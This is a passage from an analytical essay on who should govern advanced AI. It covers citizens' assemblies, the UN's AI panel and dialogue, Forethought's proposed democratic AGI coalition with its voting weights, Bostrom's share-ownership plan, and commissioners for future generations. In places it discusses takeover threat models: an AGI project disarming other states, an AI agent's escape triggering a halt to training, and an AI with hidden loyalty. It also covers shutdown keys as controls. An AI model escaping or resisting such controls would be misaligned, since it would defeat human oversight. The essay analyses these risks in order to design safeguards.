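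Stratification, the use of quotas to match a population, can correct some of the imbalances that random selection produces. Organisers could reserve a block of seats for small countries, though a member from Jamaica could hardly represent Fiji. They could also reserve seats for the people a decision affects most. The 2021 lottery selected no one from Haiti or the Pacific islands, which are among the places climate change harms most, and Curato and colleagues suggest guaranteeing such places members next time.

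For AI, it is much less obvious who those people are. They might be call-centre workers in Manila if the worry is unemployment, but they are everyone if the worry is extinction. Whoever wrote the quotas would have to decide which danger mattered most before the assembly met. Quotas also can't correct for people who refuse to take part, or for differences of opinion that nobody thought to measure.

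### Landemore's three tiers

In August 2026 Landemore proposed a faster way to consult the world. She would prefer several years of face-to-face deliberation in as many countries as possible, but doubts there is time, so her plan has three tiers. Each tier is slower and more thorough than the one before, and can correct or replace the earlier tier's results.

The process would start with a consultation in which the big AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. The models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution within months. They would report regional differences separately, for example if Europeans cared most about privacy and Africans about development and control of their own data.

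In the next tier, people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems facilitating, and test the reasons the models had given. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly with the power to ratify, amend or replace the text. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the global assembly so that the companies that started the process do not end up owning it.

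The consultation would reach far more people than the Global Assembly, but its sample could easily be less representative. It would leave out people who are offline or dislike chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini are not officially available in China, where about a sixth of humanity lives. Even a billion answers wouldn't correct for this if those left out think differently. The companies asking the questions would also have a large financial interest in the answers.

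Landemore concedes that such a document would have limited legitimacy. She points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations kept the constitutions and corrected the exclusion. This is a fair defence of a first draft, but American women waited more than 130 years after their constitution was written for a national right to vote, and decisions about superintelligence may become irreversible sooner than that.

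AI-written summaries could also distort what people say. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society. If a million people answered that religious law should limit AI, such a model might summarise this as support for "ethical safeguards", and readers would have no way to tell that the meaning had changed.

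She suggests having several models debate the draft to create a record of their disagreements. That would help if the models made different mistakes, but models trained on similar text may share a bias. A better check would be to send each summary back to a random sample of the people it describes and publish how many recognised their own views. Somebody competent and independent would have to run this check, but Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-supported deliberation.

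### The AI race as a stag hunt

A month later, after Amodei called for pacing, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed an assembly with the narrower task of helping labs and governments trust one another enough to slow down.

Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. If one leaves to catch a hare, he is sure of a small meal, but the stag escapes. All the hunters would rather have the stag, so one leaves only if he fears that another is about to leave. In AI, the stag is development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Landemore and Tang see one stag hunt among the American labs and another between the United States and China. In their view, the labs use the rivalry with China as an excuse for not slowing down.

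The following table gives made-up payoffs for two competitors, A and B, with A's first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by pacing if B paces, because 4 is more than 3, and by racing if B races, because 2 is more than 0. Both outcomes are stable, and both competitors prefer the one in which they pace. A's best choice depends on *q*, its estimate of the chance that B will pace. Pacing is worth 4*q* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so A should pace only if *q* is more than 2/3. If A puts the chance at 50%, it will race. Evidence that raised its estimate to 70% would change its decision without any threat of punishment.

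Trust is harder to achieve in a larger group. Suppose six labs face the same payoffs and a single racer is enough to make the hunt fail. If each lab is 90% likely to pace, independently of the others, there is only a 59% chance that a given lab's five rivals will all pace, and a lab that knew this would race.

The argument fails if either side prefers to race even when the other paces. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Reassuring A that B will pace is then counterproductive, because A learns that it can win by racing.

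Landemore and Tang think the labs and governments are in a stag hunt, in which each would cooperate if it trusted the others to do the same. That is plausible for chief executives who have publicly asked for a slower pace, but less so for the American and Chinese governments. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, while China's foreign ministry complained about fearmongering and "vicious competition". A leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little to gain from a safer pace and may value the lead more. Both governments could be bluffing, but if a leader does doubt the danger, an assembly that only passed on reassurances would not change that.

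### Could an assembly supply the assurance?

Landemore and Tang think assurance requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness that every side believes. Evaluators inside the labs could verify this, but rivals would not accept them as the witness. An assembly that reflected humanity's diversity and was independent of labs and governments could be that witness.

Choosing the assembly's members by lot has some advantages. A lab can't spend years cultivating them, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. Most would own no shares in AI companies and have no government career to protect. The assembly would almost certainly include both Americans and Chinese, and neither would have a majority.

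An assembly of 100 citizens can't inspect data centres itself, so if inspectors miss a secret training run, the assembly will miss it too. The assembly could contribute authority over the safety standard, which inspectors lack. It could appoint the inspectors, set the safety thresholds in public, and announce whether each lab had met them. Labs would then no longer be judged against thresholds they set themselves.

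The Chinese government would be harder to convince. If Western foundations paid for the assembly and its staff worked in English, Chinese officials could reasonably call it a Western project. The American government would have its own doubts, because a Chinese member who voted against her government's wishes would take a risk that an American member would not. A secret ballot would protect her, but it wouldn't stop Chinese officials from influencing which candidates a local organisation put forward. An assembly would therefore be more useful among labs in democratic countries, where a law could force each lab to admit the inspectors. Between the two governments, it could at most supplement inspections they had agreed on themselves.

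A public verdict might also change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone earns 5 and pacing together earns 4. If the assembly's condemnation lowered a racer's payoff by more than one point, through lost customers, staff or votes, the game would turn back into a stag hunt. Companies that sell to the public would lose more from it than a military laboratory would.

### The Citizens' Track

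The Citizens' Track on AI, which about 30 organisations support, is campaigning to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and similar processes. Its backers include the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India and Ugandan Women in AI.

In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper, held events in Geneva and published recommendations for the next UN dialogue. In September it turned to a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies, with workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington. Such assemblies could include many more people than a lottery, which gives almost nobody a seat. The Global Assembly also had community assemblies, which anyone could organise. But people who choose to organise or attend a meeting about AI are not a random sample, so their conclusions should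 not count as the world's opinion.

### Accepting a decision you voted against

Any decision about the pace of AI will disappoint many people, including some who fear for their lives and others who are waiting for a cure. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a result as legitimate "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI tools could increase it.

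The researchers recruited 181 Americans through an online research platform and had them vote on three proposals about work, including a $30 minimum wage. Some participants first gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI about their lives and opinions. Some saw a display of other people's predicted positions and could listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups: 42 had both the interview and the display, 48 only the interview, 44 only the display, and 47 neither. Everyone then learned that all three votes had gone against them.

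The table gives the effect of the display for people who had not been interviewed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Support for the policy itself | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

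People who heard the recordings trusted the process much more, although they did not change their minds about the policies. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but it reduced the display's effect on trust by 0.53, leaving a gain of only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested and so took losing worse. The same could happen in Landemore's consultation, which would invite hundreds of millions of people to tell a chatbot what they want.

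The votes were also fake. The researchers fixed every result in advance and chose which profiles to display so that the crowd appeared to support that result. They had a sound reason, since they wanted to study people who had lost, but the tool therefore increased trust in decisions that no majority had made. Some participants rightly suspected that the percentages weren't real, but hearing their own recordings reassured them.

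The tool therefore increased sociological legitimacy where there was no normative legitimacy. A government could use it to help people accept either a fair decision or a rigged one, so an independent body should check the votes before anyone plays the losers a moving recording. We also don't know whether the effect would hold outside the experiment, because the participants were paid online workers who lost a simulated vote about jobs. Six minutes of audio is unlikely to reconcile someone to losing a real vote on AI if she believes it may kill her children.

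### Members nobody elected, with no power to enforce

Voters can't remove the members of an assembly, and most people will never have heard of them. Jurors are in the same position, but they decide one case at a time under laws that elected politicians wrote. A global assembly would have no such laws to follow. In principle, everyone alive would have the same chance of a seat, but a chance of one in 82 million gives each person very little say. This is a strong reason not to let 100 people bind everyone else, but a weaker objection to their making recommendations, particularly as the decisions would otherwise fall to executives whom the public did not elect either.

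Recommendations are easy to ignore, as the Global Assembly found. Landemore expects a global constitution for AI to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite to shame those who violate it. She adds that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to preferential supplies of chips. That threat might work on a small country but would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips.

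National governments could give assemblies more force. Frazier's proposed council would rely on companies' desire for federal contracts. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly with 99 members chosen by lot recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. Nobody had to trust the members with the final decision, because the whole electorate made it. There is no world referendum, but several parliaments could promise in advance to vote on a global assembly's recommendations within, say, three months, and to publish their reasons if they rejected them.

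The remaining difficulty is that assemblies are slow. The Global Assembly took about six months from its first lottery to its final declaration, while OpenAI found flaws in its systems, fixed them and resumed training in 11 days. An assembly could not have managed that pause, nor should it have. But *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they kept to them. For example, it could decide what sort of escape by an AI agent should halt training and what evidence should allow training to restart. A company or regulator could then apply those rules overnight.

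For this to work, the assembly would have to exist before the emergency. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that campaigners were setting up a permanent global assembly, with climate change as its first subject. Giving that body a question about AI would be quicker than recruiting a new assembly from 100 random points on a map.

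## Votes for states: the UN dialogue and a proposed AGI coalition

A citizens' assembly can only make recommendations, and governments would have to carry out most of them. In 2026 the United Nations brought most of the world's governments together to talk about AI but gave them almost nothing to decide. Researchers at Forethought proposed a small coalition of democracies that would build the most powerful AI itself and might end up governing everyone else.

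### Forty experts and a two-day meeting

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) is the resolution that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews existing research and publishes a summary report each year. The dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Each member state has one vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote in August 2025.

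Both bodies have narrow mandates. The Panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", so it can tell governments that a danger exists but not what to do about it. The Dialogue takes no votes. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing one, choose the main topics and write a summary of the discussion. Both bodies may deal only with non-military AI, although the same model can be used to manage hospital records and to plan an attack. The fear that one government could use superintelligence to dominate the others is largely about military power, so it falls at least partly outside their remit.

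More than 2,600 people applied for the Panel's 40 seats, according to Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts to serve on first global, independent scientific*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, chose the nominees, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. This time the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to New Kerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts to Guide Governance*.

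Members serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The nominees listed in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* include two Americans and one person each from Russia, Iran, Israel and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The United Nations' *Panel Members* names the co-chairs as Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

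In a preliminary report released on 1 July, the Panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities (United Nations, 2026). The first Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. Guterres said there that somebody was running an experiment on our societies "without a plan, and without consent" (UN Ukraine, *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*).

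More than 3,000 participants joined the dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Five-minute speeches from every delegation would have taken more than 13 hours, or most of two working days. Beforehand, the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, had invited governments and other groups to apply to lead discussions on four themes, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Groups outside government could therefore help to run the sessions, but they did not have the formal role that the Citizens' Track wants for ordinary people. The co-chairs had the final say over the summary.

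The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging: AI is promising if people weigh its opportunities against its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can benefit from it; human rights, especially children's, need protection; and no single government or company can govern AI alone. Few governments would object to any of this. None of the points concerns how fast AI should develop or who may build superintelligence.

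The meeting still had some value. Many participants wanted developing countries to be able to build and govern AI, not just use it, and a government with no data centres may reasonably care more about that than about the pace of development in California. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to international cooperation are closing. The US–China dialogue, for example, includes only the two governments with the most influence over the pace of AI.

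The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will feed into the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Panel and the Dialogue. The review will take place during the session that opens in September 2027, and the Assembly may then decide whether the two bodies should continue. The process is therefore unlikely to produce more than an agreed list of priorities before late 2027, which no government or company will have to follow.

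### How an AI project could become a world government

In *AGI and World Government* (2026), a Forethought note, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar start from the worry that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) may not need anyone's agreement afterwards. Here, AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. They describe the note as work in progress and hold its recommendations weakly.

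Their argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose developers can make an AGI do what they intend. The first project to build one must then choose what it should aim at and whom it should obey.
2. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would then control the AGI and any successors it helped to build.
3. If AI speeds up AI research enough, AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence. The project might then be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army of machines, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up.
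4. At that point the board would decide what happened to the world. It could give power back, but only if it chose to.

The third step matters most to the argument. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much one project can do without outside suppliers. In late 2026 several companies were releasing powerful models within weeks of each other, which is some evidence against one of them pulling far ahead. But a lead of a few weeks would matter much more if AI were improving many times faster.

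Forethought thinks a private company is less likely to become a world government than a single government's project or a coalition, because the company's own government can monitor it and take it over. No higher authority can do this to a government's project, though other countries could still threaten war or withhold the equipment needed to make advanced chips. If the main chip-making countries joined the project, they could no longer withhold that equipment as outsiders. A coalition may therefore be more likely than a single government to become a world government, though it is less likely to become a dictatorship.

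### A coalition led by the United States

Given this danger, MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer the first AGI project to belong to a coalition of democratic governments. Companies' rules for shareholders and boards were not designed for political power, and a company's AGI might obey its chief executive. In a coalition, the other governments could restrain a member that became authoritarian. The coalition's rules would be temporary, because people could design better ones later with AGI's help. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances that the project would respect their sovereignty.

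Forethought's companion note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), adds detail but warns that much of it is probably wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which make essential parts of the chip supply chain. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

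Members' votes would depend on their equity in the project.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries that stop training frontier models of their own | 10% |
| Later investors, of which only countries would have votes | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including the AI's values and whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

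The first of these requirements may be weaker than it looks, because the United States could meet it alone if companies bought the whole 23% and those shares carried no votes. It would then have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. The main check is the rule that six of the nine founders must agree. The United States would need the support of five other founders, and any four could block it.

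Forethought's proposal backs up the voting rules with other safeguards. Half the data centres would be in the United States, whose government could seize them, so the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, which nobody could unlock unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

### How Intelsat shared its votes

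The plan borrows from Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States founded it in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). The Americans had the technology to build the network alone, but they chose to work with partners, partly because a shared system would win more friends in the Cold War.

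Votes depended on each country's use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted very long-distance calls within the United States, such as those to Hawaii, which helped give the country 60.1% of the votes. New members could take at most 17% between them, which kept the American share above 50.5%.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some support from Europe, which had about 31%. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia could then supply all the votes the Americans lacked, so a united Europe could delay a launch for two months but not block it. In practice, the members made most decisions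 unanimously.

The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for this favourable start. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however much the United States used the system. They also ended the American company Comsat's management of the network, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

Intelsat shows that a dominant country can accept temporary control and later give it up. But the United States needed its partners, who had to build ground stations or let Americans build them. A satellite network also could not disarm its members. An AGI project might not need its partners, and if Forethought is right that the first project could become a world government, the other members might have no way to enforce a promise to renegotiate.

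Forethought's draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If superintelligence followed AGI within months, the members could be renegotiating years after one of them had gained overwhelming power. It would be safer to settle the permanent rules before building AGI, or at least to write Intelsat's 40% cap into the first treaty, to take effect automatically on a fixed date.

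### What one person's vote would be worth

The table compares three ways of sharing votes among states. It uses populations of 1.4 million for Estonia, 340 million for the United States and 1.45 billion for India. The first figure is the country's share of all votes, and the figure in brackets is each resident's share compared with an American's.

| Rule | Estonia | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
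| One state, one vote | 0.5% (243) | 0.5% (1) | 0.5% (0.23) |
| Votes by population | 0.02% (1) | 4.1% (1) | 17.7% (1) |
| Forethought's fixed weights | 0.03% (0.13) | 52% (1) | 1.0% (0.005) |

Forethought would divide half of the reserved 10% equally among countries and the other half by population. The last row of the table assumes that these shares carry votes, that every country outside the nine founders qualifies for them, and that neither Estonia nor India buys more.

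Forethought rejects one state, one vote as arbitrary and undemocratic, because around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. That count is probably too high, since only about 65 UN members have fewer than 3.4 million people, a hundredth of the US population, but the objection is sound. It applies just as well to the companion plan, which would give each American about 220 times the voting weight of each Indian. That gap is nearly as large as Estonia's per-person advantage over the United States in the General Assembly.

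The smaller members would also have less influence than their shares of the vote suggest. The American majority would win every ordinary decision, so neither India's 1% nor Estonia's 0.03% could change the result.

Weighting votes by population would treat people equally only if governments represented them. China would have about 17% of the votes, all cast by a government that its people cannot remove. Countries with fast-growing populations would also gain votes, which is a serious problem if digital minds count, since a government could make millions of copies of them. Forethought would fix the weights in advance to prevent this, but admits that they could become very unfair over time. If one member's population doubled while another's halved, the voting weight per resident in the second would quadruple relative to the first.

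A less rigid rule could recalculate the weights after each census of humans and limit how much any country's share could rise in a decade. Another model is the European Union, where most laws need the support of at least 55% of governments, representing at least 65% of the people, so neither many tiny states nor a few huge ones can decide alone. A worldwide version would be much fairer than Forethought's weights, but the United States would have to give up its majority, and no coalition can force it to join.

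### Four leaders and a shared failure

One of the main reasons for a coalition is that several leaders are less likely than one to turn a project into a dictatorship. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the forum version of their note, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) support this with a deliberately simple model. They suppose that the leader of a democratic country has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If *n* leaders would have to act together to succeed, the chance that they all try is 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.16% for four leaders.

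Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that the leaders go wrong independently. But one event could corrupt or disable all of them at once. They might all rely on an AI with a hidden loyalty to one person, for example, or give an emergency commander unchecked power during a war. If the chance of such a shared failure is *s*, the total risk is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.2ⁿ.

| Leaders who would have to act together | Independent failures only | With a 5% chance of a shared failure |
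|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 5.0% |

With four leaders, a 5% chance of a shared failure makes the total risk about 32 times as high as the original estimate. The 5% is only an illustration, but even a 1% chance would make the total about seven times as high. Adding more countries would hardly help, because a shared failure would affect them too. Moving from one leader to four would still cut the risk from 24% to 5.2% with the 5% chance included, so a coalition is still safer than a single government in this model, but the result doesn't justify confidence that the coalition would be safe.

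A reader of the forum version made a similar objection. He thought people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so a coalition's members might start to behave like a single electorate and fail together. He would design global institutions to survive several failures at once. In the coalition, this might mean using AI systems from different developers and giving control of the shutdown switches to courts or legislatures as well as national leaders.

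The number of leaders who would have to act together also depends on the voting rules. Major decisions would take six leaders, but all others would take only the American president. If a president could take over the project through a series of ordinary decisions, such as choosing its managers and security staff, the relevant risk would be the 20% in the first row. The definition of a "major" decision could therefore matter more than the number of members.

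### Does the rest of the world add so little?

MacAskill and Hadshar doubt that the United States would accept a global democracy, and think pushing for one might lead it to go ahead alone. This is their best argument for a smaller coalition. They also argue that including everyone would bring only small benefits, because going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten.

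On this scale, replacing a dictator with a junta of ten would be as big an improvement as extending the vote from the coalition to the whole world. If we simply count people, extending the vote is a much bigger improvement, because it would add about 7.4 billion people to the about 760 million who live in the nine founding countries.

The scale makes more sense for its purpose in the note, which is to measure the diversity of moral views. The hundred-millionth person to join is unlikely to have a view that nobody else has. But diversity also depends on who joins. None of the nine founders has a Muslim or Hindu majority, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Adding Indonesia, India and Nigeria would probably bring in more new moral views than doubling the population of Germany.

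More importantly, if the project became a world government, about 91% of humanity would have to obey a body whose founders did not represent them. Under the all-subjected principle, they would have a claim to take part even if they shared all the founders' views and so added no diversity. The note replies that most beings who matter morally will live in the future, and that neither arrangement represents them. That is a reason to find a way to represent future beings, but it doesn't justify leaving out people who are alive now.

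The note also argues that a global democracy might be more likely to become authoritarian. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought military rule or a strong leader would be good for their country. In the countries most likely to join the coalition, the figure was 31%.

The countries Forethought lists all appear in a 2023 survey. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) reports a median of 31% across all 24 countries surveyed, ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. Forethought doesn't explain how it arrived at its much higher figure of 64%. It may have weighted the answers by population, in which case India alone would account for about 35 of the 64 points.

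Even if both figures are right, they are weak evidence about a world government. An Indian who wants a strong Indian leader may not want a foreign one with power over India. People can also call a system "good" without wanting it to replace democracy. When Pew asked an open question about how to improve democracy, no more than about 1% of people in any country suggested a nondemocratic system. And few people would exclude voters within a country on these grounds. In Britain, 47% of people with below-median incomes supported such a system, compared with 27% of those with higher incomes, but this is no reason to give poorer Britons fewer votes.

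### What an excluded country could object to

An Indian official could fairly call the offer to outsiders coercive. India would have to stop training frontier models. In return it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, some equity, trade in AI products and a promise not to violate its sovereignty. If it refused, the members would exclude it from AI-related trade. India has never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, largely because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. It might object to the AGI coalition for the same reason.

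The project's promise about sovereignty would be especially hard to believe, because the project would expect to be able to disarm every army on Earth. Forethought itself expects that fearful outsiders might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the project's data centres.

The companion note concedes that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It argues that the likely alternative is the United States acting alone, and that a coalition would at least give somebody else a say. That may well be true, and a Nigerian might be somewhat safer if the US president needed the agreement of Germany and Japan. But being better than the United States acting alone would not by itself give the coalition a right to rule people abroad.

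Outsiders would have more reason to trust the project if they could stop it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys with which to send regular approvals to the data centres. The machines would keep running only while enough approvals arrived. If 15 countries held keys and ten had to approve, any six could halt the project, but no fewer could. If India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria were among the key-holders, they and two others could shut the machines down if the project broke its promises, although they could not choose the AI's values. They would have to act before the project could run without those data centres.

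### Buying a say in AGI

Bostrom designed the keys for a rival plan, in which influence would come mainly from owning shares. Under Open Global Investment, one or more companies would develop AGI, subject to government regulation, and people and governments around the world could invest in them. He thinks the AI industry already resembles this plan to some extent, because anyone with access to a stock market can buy shares in some of the companies.

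He sees several advantages over a new international organisation. Company law is already established and tested, while a treaty could take years. Private investors could provide the funding. If a government and its richest citizens owned part of the leading company, the government would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

In his example, a single company in the United States sells shares worldwide, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one foreign country. Class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares ten, and class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be only for citizens of countries that had accepted rules on responsible AI, and the company could give class C shares to its founders and other key parties. Bostrom stresses that the numbers are illustrative. Under these voting weights, if there were 999,000 class A shares and 1,000 class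 C shares, the class C holders would own 0.1% of the company but have just over half the votes.

Bostrom argues that his plan would still be more equal than a project run by the US government. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, 4.2% of humanity, shared control equally and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership.

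By the same calculation, a coalition whose nine founders shared control equally among their people would score about 0.91, so Bostrom's plan has no clear advantage over such a coalition. Plans with similar scores can also give power to very different people. A cleaner in Ohio could vote for the government that ran an American project, while an investor in Lagos could not. Under Bostrom's plan, the investor would gain influence and the cleaner would lose it. If the company were worth $1 trillion and the cleaner saved $100 for shares, she would own one ten-billionth of it.

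The plan would mainly favour people who are already rich, since the wealthiest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. It would also favour the company's founders, countries with large sovereign wealth funds, and the fund managers who vote on other people's shares. Three of these managers control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. The US government would also benefit, because it would collect most of the company's taxes and keep the power to regulate it.

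Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but says they would probably have even less in a purely American project. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for them and decide democratically how to vote. This would help, but a charity would have to raise $10 billion to buy 1% of a trillion-dollar company, and the people most at risk may not be the ones who have shares bought for them.

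To reassure foreign investors, the US government would promise not to nationalise the company, and lawyers would make seizing it as difficult and costly as possible. This could stop a president from taking control of AGI for himself. It could also obstruct a later Congress elected to end private ownership of superintelligence, though Congress could still regulate the company or halt its work on more advanced models. People in other countries would have to rely on any shares they held, their governments' rules for AI products, and diplomacy. As a last resort, their governments could seize any of the company's data centres on their territory.

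## Speaking for people who are not yet born

People born after superintelligence arrives might live under it all their lives, but plans to divide votes among states or shareholders give them no vote. A few governments have appointed someone to speak for future people, usually on the environment or public services, but the two offices with the most power to obstruct a government did not last.

### Israel, Hungary, Wales and the UN

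In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations and put a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, in charge. He could demand information from government bodies and give an opinion on most bills outside defence and foreign affairs. He could also ask for time to prepare the opinion, which gave him some power to delay legislation. Members of the Knesset complained about the cost and the interference. They did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and they abolished the commission in 2010.

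Hungary's parliament elected an environmental lawyer, Sándor Fülöp, as commissioner for future generations in 2008. He investigated citizens' complaints, commented on draft laws and could go to court over serious environmental damage. Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and wrote a new constitution. From 2012 a single commissioner for fundamental rights replaced several specialised ones, and Fülöp's office became a deputy's post. The deputy can recommend a constitutional challenge but cannot bring one. The commissioner for minorities was also demoted to a deputy, so hostility to future people was probably not the main reason for the change. The new constitution also requires the state to preserve natural resources for future generations, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court relied on that requirement to strike down a law that let people drill wells without a permit.

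Wales passed its Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015 and created a Future Generations Commissioner the next year. The commissioner's *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) lists his powers, which are mostly to advise 55 public bodies, encourage good practice and monitor progress. He can also formally review public bodies. The First Minister, whose government he is supposed to challenge, appoints him.

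The Act has had some successes. Price's *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* reports that a seaweed farm used it to win an appeal against a short-term licence. The commissioner, Derek Walker, wrote in *A Warning from the Future* (2026) that the government elected in May had taken up some of his recommendations, including a national food strategy. But the Act has not stopped public bodies from putting this year's budget first. Funding for preventing illness has fallen, and the commissioner's 2025 report called this "an act of collective self-sabotage", according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*.

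The Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, reviewed the Act after ten years. Its report, *Fit for the Future?* (2026), found that progress had been slow and mixed, and that few people had heard of the Act. The committee thought the commissioner's reviews worked well, but an accounting rule prevented him from carrying over money to pay for them. It wanted the next government to consider letting him bring legal challenges and having the Senedd appoint and fund him. The Caerphilly Observer reported that one committee member had warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise".

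The UN's member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. They promised to take future people's interests into account, but no court can enforce the promise. The secretary-general proposed a Special Envoy for Future Generations, but the post was still a proposal when Price wrote about it. Governments are due to review the declaration in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2028.

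The histories of these three national offices fit an obvious explanation, though three cases are too few to prove it. A politician who abolishes a pensioners' commissioner may lose pensioners' votes, but future people cannot vote against a politician who abolishes their office. An office that only gives advice is easy for a government to tolerate. Writing the office into the constitution would help protect it, unless the government can rewrite the constitution, as Orbán's could.

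None of these offices could have done much about superintelligence. Israel's commissioner had no say on defence. The Welsh commissioner's latest report has a section on AI, but the commissioner advises Welsh public bodies and has no power over AI laboratories in California.

### What is hard about representing the unborn

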